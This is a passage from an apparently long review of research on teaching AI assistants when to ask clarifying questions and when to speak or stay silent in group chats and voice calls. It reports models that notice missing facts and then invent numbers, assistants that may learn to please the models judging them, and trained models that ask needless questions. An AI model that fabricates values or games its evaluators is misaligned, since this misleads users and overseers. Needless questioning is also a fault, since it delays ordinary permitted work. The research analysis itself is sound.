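Scoring the exchanges that follow a reply still makes a difference of its own. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the other asked about the user's preferences. A judge that rated the helpfulness of the next message scored the code higher. A score for correct code gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other had no code. Adding length and interactivity to the score put the question slightly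 ahead, and including the later exchanges put it clearly ahead.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o played the assistant and wrote several candidate messages at each turn, and the highest-scoring one continued the conversation. They then trained Llama on these conversations, either by fine-tuning on the best messages or by DPO on pairs of better and worse ones. In the second stage, Llama generated its own messages and they trained it on the scores, using PPO for the fine-tuned model and another round of DPO for the DPO model.

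### What CollabLLM gained in simulation

The three tasks were to write a document resembling one of 100 online articles, solve one of 600 programming problems, and solve one of 200 hard math problems. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who knew the goal but described it vaguely at first. For comparison, the researchers tested an untrained Llama prompted to ask clarifying questions.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained with PPO | Trained with two rounds of DPO |
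|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents (0 to 100) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, math | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

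The paper reports that the DPO version of CollabLLM improved on the prompted model by 18.5 percent in task performance and 46.3 percent in interactivity, averaged across the three tasks. These are relative gains, and the absolute gains in task performance are modest. In math, for example, the trained model solved 33 of the 200 problems and the prompted one solved 25. The interactivity gain is mainly evidence that training worked as designed, because a language model's rating of interactivity was part of the reward.

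In a separate test on documents, rewards with windows of one, two, and three exchanges all beat rewards that scored only the immediate message. Wu and colleagues chose two exchanges to balance performance against computation.

Training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. The researchers gave the version trained on code ambiguous and clear questions about reading passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 percent before training. But it answered only 72.3 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 percent, so its rate of needless clarifying questions nearly tripled.

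### CollabLLM with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 paid online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained Llama, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM. Participants using it spent 10.4 percent less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6 percent less than those using the prompted one. The prompted group therefore took about 6 percent longer than the untrained group, probably because the prompted model often asked unnecessary questions.

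Among participants who used CollabLLM, 56.9 percent gave their document a score of 9 or 10, compared with 39.3 percent of those who used the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two models rose. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything." One CollabLLM user liked being asked about things they had never thought of, but another had to repeat information.

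This user study is some of the best evidence that training a model to look ahead can help real users, but its design limits what it shows. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so they couldn't take a decent first draft and leave, as many users would. They also judged their own documents. Because CollabLLM was trained on GPT-4o's messages, some of its advantage over the two versions of Llama without this training may come from imitating a stronger model. The comparison of look-ahead windows and immediate rewards is better evidence that looking ahead helps, but it used only simulated users.

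### Why training on checkable answers discourages questions

When a program checks the answers, asking a question gets zero reward, and GRPO can give it negative credit. Suppose a model attempts a problem five times, solves it four times and asks a question once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the question gets a credit of −2. That is appropriate if the problem included all the information needed to solve it, but a model trained only on such problems never encounters a case where it should have asked.

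In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the habit carries over to incomplete problems. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on math with checkable answers, then revealed new problems piece by piece, as Laban and colleagues had done. After training, the models more often attempted an answer before they had all the pieces. Their accuracy in these conversations still rose, from 17.0 to 26.1 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.4 to 47.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers credit this gain to better math skills.

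The models often detect that something is missing but continue anyway. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a model writes "we need to know" early in its response, then "let us assume," and continues with an invented number. In the paper's preliminary tests, more than 47 percent of the text came after the first sign of doubt.

### Three rewards for asking

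Wang and colleagues' remedy, Illocution-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ICPO), adds incomplete problems to the training set and scores them differently. "Illocution" is a term from the philosophy of language for what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as making a request. Another language model removes one or two facts from a problem and later classifies the response. The reward is

- for a complete problem, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise;
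- for an incomplete problem, 1 if the response asks a question, discusses the problem, hedges or refuses, and 0 if it attempts an answer.

With ICPO, accuracy in the piece-by-piece conversations reached 32.8 percent for the smaller model and 55.4 percent for the larger one. The average improvement over standard training on checkable answers was about 22 percent. The paper reports a 75 percent improvement over standard training, but its figures show a gain that large only over the untrained models. Accuracy on complete math problems barely changed.

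ICPO gives a refusal the same reward as a good question, so training doesn't favor the question. The test can't reveal this weakness because its simulated user, like Laban's, supplies the next piece of the task either way, while a real user who read "I can't solve this" might leave.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the quality of the clarifying question instead. The model writes its private reasoning and its question in separately marked sections. It gets up to one point for following this format, plus a score from a language model that judges qualities such as whether the question is relevant and specific. The reward doesn't depend on whether the user gets what they wanted.

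The trained model, Qwen2.5 7B, helped simulated users with tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. It completed 46.2 percent of them, up from 25.6 percent before training, and the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 44.1 percent. However, DPO reached 45.7 percent by training on pairs of conversations, one that succeeded and included clarifying questions and one that failed and had none. The difference from SpeakRL is well within the margin of error, so the gain probably comes more from the training conversations than from SpeakRL's reward.

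Under SpeakRL's rule, a response must include a question to earn the full reward, even when the request is clear. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. They also trained and tested the model on material from the same part of one dataset. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't ask too many questions on these tasks, but they don't show how it would respond to complete requests.

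Of the three methods, only the one in *Pause or Fabricate?*, called GRIL, rewards both the decision to ask and the use of the reply. During training, the model has up to four turns. If it says that information is missing, and it is right, the software supplies the missing sentence and the model continues. For an incomplete problem, the reward is

$$0.3 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7 \times [\text{final answer correct}]$$

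where $n$ is the number of turns the model used before it pointed out the gap, and the bracket is 1 or 0. The first term applies only if it does point out the gap. For a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1, and asking for information costs 2. The table assumes that the basic rewards for noticing a gap and for a correct answer are both 1.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incomplete problem: reports the gap at once, then solves it | 1.00 |
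| Incomplete problem: guesses once, reports the gap, then solves it | 0.85 |
| Incomplete problem: reports the gap at once, then gets it wrong | 0.30 |
| Complete problem: solves it directly | 1.00 |
| Complete problem: asks needlessly, then solves it | −1.00 |

These rewards strongly discourage questions. Guessing first lowers the reward by only 0.15 on an incomplete problem, while asking first lowers it by 2 on a complete one. If the model could always recover from a rejected guess, it would do best to ask first only when it was at least 93 percent sure that something was missing. The calculation is the same as for a user who can correct a wrong guess, except that here the model is always corrected.

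GRIL raised the share of incomplete problems that Qwen2.5 1.5B identified from 4.6 to 90.8 percent, and the share it eventually solved from 1.8 to 61.6 percent. After fine-tuning on the same mix of problems, the model identified 64.6 percent and solved 31.6 percent. Much of the starting model's failure came from lack of instruction, since telling it that information might be missing raised the share solved to 21.0 percent without any training.

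After GRIL training, the model's accuracy on a standard set of complete school math problems rose from 52.0 to 69.7 percent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps made its reasoning more careful, but half of the training problems were complete, so ordinary practice may explain the gain. On an even mix of complete and incomplete problems, 96.1 percent of the gaps the model reported were real. Given that figure and the share of gaps it found, the model made needless requests for information on 3.5 percent of complete problems, up from roughly 2 percent. At that rate, if only one problem in ten were incomplete, over a quarter of its requests would be needless.

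The model only has to report that information is insufficient, without working out what to ask, and the software provides exactly the right sentence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may refuse, be unsure or give the wrong detail. When they mixed irrelevant remarks into the reply, success fell to 47.2 percent, still far above the untrained model's 12.8 percent.

### Whether training with a simulated user helps real ones

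Most of these methods rely on a language model to play the user or to judge the assistant's messages, and the researchers behind ICPO, SpeakRL and GRIL tested them only with software in the user's place. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues examined how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with GRPO in conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models rated the helpfulness of each whole conversation, and every message in it shared the score. Only the simulated user differed:

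- a role-playing model, told to act as a user with a given goal, using a prompt from CollabLLM's authors;
- the same model, but with a real person's opening message;
- the same again, with a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user;
- a model fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, also starting from a real opening message.

All four simulators were based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging each reply. They also had the assistants talk to simulators that weren't used in their training. In addition, 283 people compared three of the assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic role-playing model, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

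| Simulated user in training | Score with role-playing user (0 to 100) | Score with fine-tuned user (0 to 100) | Win rate over untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate over untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | | |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| With real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| With personalities as well | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | Not tested |
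| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model to the untrained one only 50.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing model (53.4 to 61.1). By contrast, all four kinds of training appeared to produce large and nearly equal improvements when judged only with the role-playing user.

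Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between training and use. Role-playing models write clear, cooperative and predictable messages, while people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with role-playing models has had no practice handling this behavior. Consistent with this, the gap between an assistant trained with a role-playing model and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator grew with each turn when both talked to the simulator, but stayed roughly flat when both talked to a role-playing model.

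Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on WildBench from 67.9 percent to 75.0 percent, but using a larger and more capable role-playing model brought no significant improvement. Unless it has learned from real messages, a more capable model probably plays a user who is more articulate but no more typical.

The comparison with people doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages while the basic role-playing one wrote its own. On WildBench, adding real openings accounted for 4.5 points of the 13-percentage-point gap between them. Developers who can't train a simulator could get this part of the benefit by collecting real first messages.

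The judges are another likely source of error. Even with the fine-tuned simulated user, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, a gain that people didn't notice. The two models that gave these scores had also given the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly, a problem that a more realistic simulator can't correct.

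The study also provides little evidence about restraint. It rewarded helpfulness, with no penalty for length and no credit for asking questions. At each turn, participants compared two replies side by side and continued from the one they chose, so like ordinary raters, they judged each message before seeing how it affected the rest of the conversation. They often described the winning assistant as personal and attentive to context, but some found its replies too long.

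### What this means for results from simulation

These findings make CollabLLM's results harder to interpret, because it improved people's experience even though it was trained with a role-playing user. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell why. CollabLLM used a larger model, conversations written by GPT-4o, and a reward that included task success, length and interactivity. Its participants also used one assistant throughout instead of choosing between replies.

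When researchers have tested a method only in simulation, a gain shows that the assistant has learned to deal with that simulator. How far the gain carries over to real users probably depends on the task. On WildBench, the assistants trained with the basic role-playing model and with the fine-tuned simulator did about equally well on math and coding. They differed most on creative writing, role-play and editing, where success depends more on following what the user wants. ICPO's and GRIL's gains on math problems may therefore be fairly robust once the missing facts are available, but both methods assume that the user will supply those facts, which is much less safe.

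Role-playing users may also exaggerate the value of asking questions. The prompt that Suh and colleagues took from CollabLLM instructs the simulated user to start with a vague request and let the AI ask for clarification. An assistant trained with such a user learns that requests are usually incomplete and that users usually answer questions, but neither is true of everyone.

Testing an assistant with a different simulator is an inexpensive way to catch some of these problems before a study with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, this test correctly showed that the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was better, but it did not reveal that training with the role-playing simulator had produced no improvement people could detect.

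Even a fine-tuned simulator has only learned how people respond to the assistants in its training data. As a new assistant's behavior changes, the simulator receives messages unlike any in that data, and its replies may become unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest starting partway through real conversations and simulating only a few turns. But a short simulation may end before the benefit of a good question appears, which would bring back some of the bias against asking that these methods are meant to remove.

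## Training models to stay silent in group chats

The simulated users in the previous section write only to the assistant, so it should reply to every message. In a group chat, most messages are for other people, and an assistant that answered all of them would soon take over the conversation. If it replied only when mentioned by name, it couldn't warn users who were planning a trip around a ferry that doesn't run. To do better, it has to decide whether each message needs a reply. OpenAI taught ChatGPT to do this for its group chats but published no figures, so the public evidence comes mostly from researchers who trained small open models.

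### One decision after every message

*Beyond What to Say* (2026) notes that an assistant in a text group chat must keep deciding whether to contribute. The usual method is to run the model after every new message and have it produce either a silent token or a reply. In this invented example, Priya, Tom and Lena are planning a trip.

| New message | Model's output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Priya asks who can drive on Saturday | Silent token | The question is for Tom and Lena |
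| Tom offers to drive | Silent token | Priya has her answer |
| Lena asks if the ferry leaves at 9:30 | Silent token | Tom or Priya may know |
| Tom says it does | "The 9:30 ferry only runs on weekdays. Saturday's first one is at 10:15." | Tom is wrong, and the mistake would spoil the plan |
| Priya suggests leaving later | Silent token | The group has what it needs |

The third decision is debatable, because answering Lena at once would have prevented Tom's mistake.

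For fine-tuning, developers turn this chat into five examples, each pairing the messages so far with the right output. Four of the five teach the model to stay silent.

### DiscussLLM's invented discussions

Few recordings exist of groups talking with a well-behaved assistant, so Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *DiscussLLM*, had a language model invent them. They started with questions from the website Yahoo! Answers. For each one, Llama 3 8B made up a social setting and chose one of five kinds of useful intervention:

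- correcting a factual error
- defining a concept that people have misunderstood
- providing relevant data
- pointing to a source
- drawing several views together or reframing the discussion

The same model then wrote a discussion among two to six people in which someone says something that calls for this intervention, and an assistant named Nexus speaks exactly once. At every other turn, the correct output is the silent token, which the researchers wrote as a greater-than sign.

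In one design, a single Llama 3 8B model is trained to produce either the silent token or the reply. In the other, a much smaller classifier decides whether to speak and calls a separate Llama model only when a reply is needed. The single model correctly stayed silent on 96.6 percent of silent turns, compared with 93.2 percent for the classifier and 81.7 percent for Llama without training. But the classifier took 5.9 milliseconds per turn, compared with 30.1 for the single model, and used about a thirtieth of the memory. These savings matter for an assistant that has to check every message, most of which need no reply.

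The accuracy figures cover only the turns where silence was correct. A model that never spoke would score 100 percent, so the figures don't show how often either design stayed silent when it could have helped. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that they still need people to evaluate the interventions.

### Labels from meetings, television and earnings calls

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead took its labels from existing conversations, using recorded design meetings, scripts of the television comedy *Friends*, and earnings calls, in which company executives discuss financial results. After each utterance, a model playing any of the other participants should speak if that person spoke next and stay silent otherwise. This produced about 120,000 decisions.

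Eight models did poorly without training. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on speaking turns and on silent turns, so always speaking or never speaking scores 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 60.5 to 64.5 percent depending on the source. Most of the models spoke far too often. Fine-tuning helped five of the six open models considerably, and Mistral 7B improved most on the meetings:

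| Situation of the person the model plays | Correct output | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone addresses them directly | Speak | 89.2% | 81.0% |
| They are active in the exchange, but nobody addresses them | Speak | 83.3% | 58.9% |
| They are a bystander | Stay silent | 14.7% | 86.5% |
| Others refer to them or involve them without expecting an answer | Stay silent | 8.3% | 61.8% |
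| Balanced accuracy | | 48.9% | 72.3% |

Mistral learned to stay out of other people's exchanges, but it also missed more of its own turns.

Three people tried the same task on 360 moments from *Friends* and averaged 63.8 percent, while the best fine-tuned model reached 72.5 percent on that source. The model learned to predict what the scriptwriters did, which probably doesn't make it a better judge of when to speak, since a sensible person might do something else. In one scene, Chandler tells Joey to "get there faster" and Joey only gasps, so the correct output is silence, and answering Chandler would be marked as a mistake even though it wouldn't be rude.

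### Missed and unwanted interventions in When2Speak

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) extended DiscussLLM's method. The researchers used OpenAI's language models to generate 16,000 conversations, in varied tones and styles, between two to six human speakers and an assistant that usually spoke one to three times. In 86 percent of the cases where the assistant spoke, nobody had addressed it. The researchers then split the conversations into 216,799 examples, in each of which the model had to decide whether to speak based on the last eight messages. A model that sees only eight messages can't tell that someone answered the question ten messages ago.

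The researchers measured the two possible errors separately. The missed intervention rate is the share of turns calling for an intervention on which the model stayed silent. The false interruption rate is the share of turns calling for silence on which it spoke. A model that always stays silent has a missed intervention rate of 100 percent and a false interruption rate of 0 percent, and a model that always speaks has the reverse, so neither rate is very informative alone.

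Before training, most models spoke far too often. Llama 3.1 8B interrupted on 73.1 percent of the turns when it should have stayed silent, though Qwen3 8B never spoke. After fine-tuning, open models with at least 4 billion parameters interrupted on about 4 or 5 percent of these turns, and OpenAI's models did so somewhat more often. But the open models also stayed silent about half the times they should have spoken. Using a larger model helped only slightly, and Llama 3.3 70B still failed to speak 48.8 percent of the time when it should have. Two smaller models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, learned never to speak.

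### Why fine-tuning favors silence

In the test data, 87 percent of turns call for silence. Suppose a cue, such as two people disagreeing about a fact, appears in 60 percent of the turns that call for an intervention and 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 turns, it will appear in 78 of the 130 speaking turns and 87 of the 870 silent ones. When the cue appears, the chance that the model should speak is 78 out of 165, or 47 percent. Silence is still slightly more likely, so a model that picks the likelier output will miss all 78 interventions, even though the cue is good evidence that it should speak.

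In *Multi-Party Chat* (2023), Wei, Shuster and colleagues trained a model on three-person role-play in a fantasy game, where each character was silent in two-thirds of the examples. The model tended to produce only silent tokens, so they discarded some of the silent examples. Their best version, trained after discarding 90 percent of the silent examples, identified the next speaker 36.5 percent of the time, barely above the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

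Training one model to both decide whether to speak and write the reply can make it miss more interventions. Nama and colleagues' main models chose only between a silent token and a speak token. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the reply instead of the speak token, it missed 76.8 percent of interventions, up from 52.1 percent. One likely reason is that a reply can begin in many ways. If the silent token has a probability of 40 percent and three possible opening words have 20 percent each, speaking is more likely overall, but the silent token is still the most likely single output. DiscussLLM's combined model could have the same weakness, and its accuracy figure would not reveal it.

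### What reinforcement learning changed

To get more interventions, Nama and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B further training with GRPO. The reward had these parts:

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Right choice between speaking and silence | +1 |
| Wrong choice | −1 |
| Extra penalty for an unwanted intervention | −λ, where λ is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |
| Bonus if a warranted intervention is of the right kind | +0.3 |
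| Timing adjustment when the model speaks | +0.1 if at most two turns early, down to −0.1 |

Averaged over three runs for each value of λ, the missed intervention rate fell from 52.1 percent to between 18.6 and 21.8 percent. The false interruption rate rose from 4.4 percent to between 19.5 and 22.7 percent, about twice the researchers' target of 10 percent or less.

The paper attributes the improvement to a reward that treats the two errors differently, but the extra penalty applies to unwanted interventions, which by itself should make the model quieter. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 for an unwanted intervention and 1 for a missed one. The more likely cause is how the researchers chose the training examples. Half of each batch called for speaking, compared with 13 percent of the test data. In a balanced batch of 1,000 turns, the cue from the earlier example would appear in 300 speaking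 turns and 50 silent ones, so speaking would be right 86 percent of the time when the cue appeared. The researchers report that without this balancing the model quickly learned never to speak. When the reward depended only on whether the model chose correctly, with no extra penalty or bonuses, the missed intervention rate had already fallen to 20.1 percent.

The extra penalty, λ, may have had almost no effect, because GRPO compares attempts at the same message and rescales the differences. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a message that calls for silence and speaks in two. With no extra penalty, the rewards are 1 for silence and −1 for speaking, which GRPO turns into credits of 0.58 and −1.73. With λ at 1, the rewards are 1 and −2, but the credits are the same. This would explain why larger values of λ didn't steadily reduce interruptions in the experiment. A developer who wants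 a quieter model would do better to change the mix of examples, or to require a higher probability before the model speaks, as Nama and colleagues suggest.

The rates can also understate how serious the new interruptions are, because silent turns are much more common. The table converts Llama's results at λ = 0.5 into counts for 1,000 messages, 130 of which call for an intervention.

| | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
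|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted interventions made | 113 | 62 | 106 |
| Warranted interventions missed | 17 | 68 | 24 |
| Unwanted interventions | 636 | 38 | 197 |
| Share of all interventions that were warranted | 15% | 62% | 35% |

Reinforcement learning added 44 useful interventions and 159 unwanted ones to those the fine-tuned model made. This is an improvement only if missing a useful intervention is at least 3.6 times as bad as making an unwanted one. That may be true for an assistant that warns hospital staff about drug doses, but probably not for one that adds facts to a chat about holidays. The main part of the researchers' reward counts both errors equally, so the fine-tuned model would do better by that measure on the test data.

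### Whose idea of good timing

All these figures depend on the labels being right. In the synthetic datasets, one language model decides when a remark is useful, writes the remark and writes people's reactions to it. In an example from DiscussLLM, a group discusses why 911 is the American emergency number. Mike says it comes from the *Titanic*, and Sarah agrees before Nexus, the assistant, steps in. Someone else might have corrected Mike at once. Nexus doesn't say that the story is false, but another speaker thanks it for the correction. The rarity of interventions in When2Speak also comes from an instruction that the assistant should appear one to three times, rather than from observing how often groups want help.

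Human transcripts avoid this circularity, but an assistant shouldn't always speak when the people in them did. People in a meeting speak to agree, joke or defend their own work, which an assistant has less reason to do. They also stay silent for reasons that may not apply to an assistant. If nobody answers a question about a ferry because nobody knows the timetable, a model trained on the transcript learns to stay silent when it could help.

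Researchers can also label real conversations after they happen. For *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had several language models mark where an assistant should step into software discussions and meetings, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. But those reviewers weren't members of the groups.

*When Should AI Chime In?* uses timing judgments from the chat participants themselves. After 35 typed chats, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group, then marked the best point for each message and the range of points they would have accepted. They all chose the same best point for only 30 percent of messages, but for 77 percent there was at least one point that everyone accepted. Scoring a model against a dataset with a single correct turn therefore penalizes many interventions that the group would have accepted.

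When models read these chats one message at a time, they placed the remark at someone's preferred point in 19.0 percent of cases, and 46.4 percent of their placements came before anyone would have accepted it. Outsiders who did the same task also struggled, with 23.7 percent at a preferred point and 39.7 percent too early. When the models could see the whole conversation, 57.8 percent of their choices matched a preferred point, so much of the difficulty lies in predicting where the conversation will go. In 92.8 percent of the explanations examined, the models justified speaking by the remark's relevance, and in only 0.14 percent did they consider speaking later.

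Participants made these labels with hindsight. The remarks they judged were written to be helpful, so in only 4 percent of judgments did participants decide that a remark should not appear at all. The labels are therefore better evidence about when to speak than about whether to speak. The researchers didn't train a model on them, and 384 messages would be a small training set.

An untrained model can also be too quiet in one role and too talkative in another, depending on the labels and instructions used. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to stand in for an absent person at a meeting, and the models stayed silent on 51.4 percent of that person's opportunities to talk.

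### Trained models in live groups

DiscussLLM, Speak or Stay Silent and When2Speak all tested their models on fixed transcripts, where an unwanted remark can't annoy anyone or change what people say next. A few other projects put trained models into live conversations. Wei and colleagues had people role-play with their models, but they highlight improvements in qualities such as consistency and engagement, not timing.

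*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder et al., 2025) describes an assistant trained to listen to a spoken conversation and whisper one to three words into one person's ear. A small model decides when help might be useful, and a larger one either writes the words or stays silent. Fifteen people used it while answering questions about material they had just read. They rated its disruption of the conversation at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.73 when they consulted ChatGPT themselves, and their accuracy was similar with both. But an unwanted whisper does less harm than an unwanted message to a whole group, because only one person hears it and it doesn't take anyone's turn to speak.

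The most direct test is *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected real messages from nearly 50 group chats and had GPT-4o label where an assistant should step in. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between silence and five kinds of intervention, including emotional support and calming a conflict. GPT-4o writes a reply only if this model decides to speak. Thirty people chatted in groups with different versions of the system and rated them. The timing of the system's messages scored 4.38 out of 5 with the trained model making the decision and 3.11 without it, while ratings for usefulness and conciseness barely changed.

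This is good evidence that training a model to decide when to speak can improve how people experience its timing, although the study was small and its participants chatted on assigned topics. The labels were designed to favor speaking too often over missing a chance to help, and people may tolerate more interruptions in a study than in their own family chat. Shen and colleagues also didn't include an assistant that speaks only when someone mentions it, so the ratings can't show whether people want an assistant to join in uninvited at all.

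## How speech models decide when to talk

Before a spoken assistant replies, it has to work out whether the other person has finished or is only pausing.

### Waiting for silence

The older method uses software called voice activity detection to wait for a fixed stretch of silence. OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice agents, turns this detection on by default in spoken conversations, according to OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*. The default wait is 500 milliseconds of silence. A shorter wait brings faster replies, but the model may then jump in when the user pauses briefly, according to the programming documentation page *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*.

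Suppose a caller tells a restaurant's voice agent, "I'd like a table for," pauses for 0.7 seconds to count the guests, says "five, on," pauses for 1.2 seconds to check a calendar, and finishes with "Thursday."

| Threshold | First pause (0.7 s) | Second pause (1.2 s) | Silence after "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Agent interrupts | Agent interrupts | At least 0.5 s |
| 1.0 s | Agent waits | Agent interrupts | At least 1.0 s |
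| 1.5 s | Agent waits | Agent waits | At least 1.5 s |

Only the longest threshold lets the caller finish, but it makes the agent wait 1.5 seconds after every turn, even a simple "yes," and producing the reply takes more time. People usually respond after about 0.2 seconds. A shorter threshold reduces the delay but makes the agent more likely to interrupt, because a pause to think can last as long as the silence after a finished turn.

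### Predicting the end of a turn

A listener knows that "I'd like a table for" is unfinished, however long the pause. Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze built two early systems designed to use such cues. TurnGPT (2020) is a language model that predicts from the words so far whether a turn is about to end. Voice Activity Projection (2022) learns from recordings to predict who will be speaking in the next moments. It needs no human labels because the rest of each recording shows who spoke next.

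Commercial services have adopted a similar idea. OpenAI's *Server events* describes a detector that estimates how likely the user is to have finished speaking and adjusts its waiting time accordingly, so it waits longer if the user trails off with "uhhm." OpenAI cautions that this method can make replies slower.

A better detector would help the restaurant's caller, but it would still pass only whole turns to the language model. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out that a system can reply with almost no gap only if it starts preparing before the user stops, which older systems can't do because they wait for a silence first. If the software runs the language model only after the user finishes, the model also can't say "mm-hm" or interrupt while the user is talking.

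### Models that listen while they speak

A full-duplex model doesn't wait for whole turns, so it has to keep choosing whether to speak. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* writes its choice at each moment $t$ as

$$P(z_t, a_t \mid H_t) = P(z_t \mid H_t) \; P(a_t \mid z_t, H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is everything the model has heard and said so far, $z_t$ is either "speak" or "silence," and $a_t$ is the next piece of audio. The first factor on the right covers whether to speak now, and the second covers what to say. Many models make the first choice only implicitly, by producing audio that happens to be silent.

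The best-known early example is Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024. Moshi processes the user's audio and its own as parallel streams. It also writes the words it is speaking in a text stream, which it fills with padding tokens between words. *HiPLEX* (2026) gives Moshi's clock rate as 12.5 frames a second, so Moshi chooses between padding and speech every 80 milliseconds. The padding tokens resemble the silent tokens of a group-chat assistant, except that the assistant makes this choice once per message. PersonaPlex, which Nvidia released in January 2026, builds on Moshi and lets developers set its voice and role.

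Thinking Machines applied the principle to a much larger model, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time (SiliconANGLE, May 11, 2026). This interaction model alternates 200-millisecond slices of input and output. Silence is one possible output, so the model can keep listening through a pause without a separate detector. In the restaurant call, it would process the 0.7-second pause as three or four slices, and could stay silent in each because "a table for" is incomplete without a number.

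Such a short cycle leaves little time to reason. Thinking Machines says its larger models are still too slow to run this way, so the interaction model keeps talking with the user while a separate background model works on difficult questions. The interaction model also needs a reliable connection, since late audio disrupts the conversation.

### What the interaction model's scores measure

Thinking Machines reports an average turn-taking delay of 0.40 seconds for its model, compared with 0.57 seconds for its closest competitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its minimal reasoning setting. These figures come from the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, which Thinking Machines calls FD-bench. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) distinguishes the Full-Duplex-Bench series from a different benchmark named FD-Bench.

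The delay alone can be misleading. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) notes that the benchmark counts a reply that starts before the user has finished as a delay of zero, so a model that talks over people can appear fast. In *HiPLEX*'s tests, Moshi had a delay of zero but a takeover rate of only 38.7 percent, meaning the share of cases where it took over after the user had yielded the turn. Thinking Machines reports the delay but not the takeover rate.

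On *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), the interaction model scored 77.8. Gemini was the best of the other models at 54.3, and GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 46.8. The benchmark plays one of about 500 synthetic recordings while the model is talking, and GPT-4o reads the transcript to classify what the model does next. The table shows how often three older systems did the right thing.

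| What happens while the model talks | Right response | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Amazon Nova Sonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts with a new request | Respond to it | 78% | 33% | 24% |
| The user says "uh-huh" | Continue | 70% | 93% | 98% |
| The user talks to someone else | Continue | 2% | 99% | 90% |
| Someone talks in the background | Continue | 4% | 30% | 98% |

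GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking for nearly every voice, while Nova Sonic mostly kept talking, even when people wanted to interrupt. A model therefore has to distinguish interruptions from other speech to get a high average, and the interaction model's lead is evidence that it does this better than its competitors. The test doesn't cover whether a silent model should start talking, because the model is already speaking in every case.

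### GPT-Live and later releases

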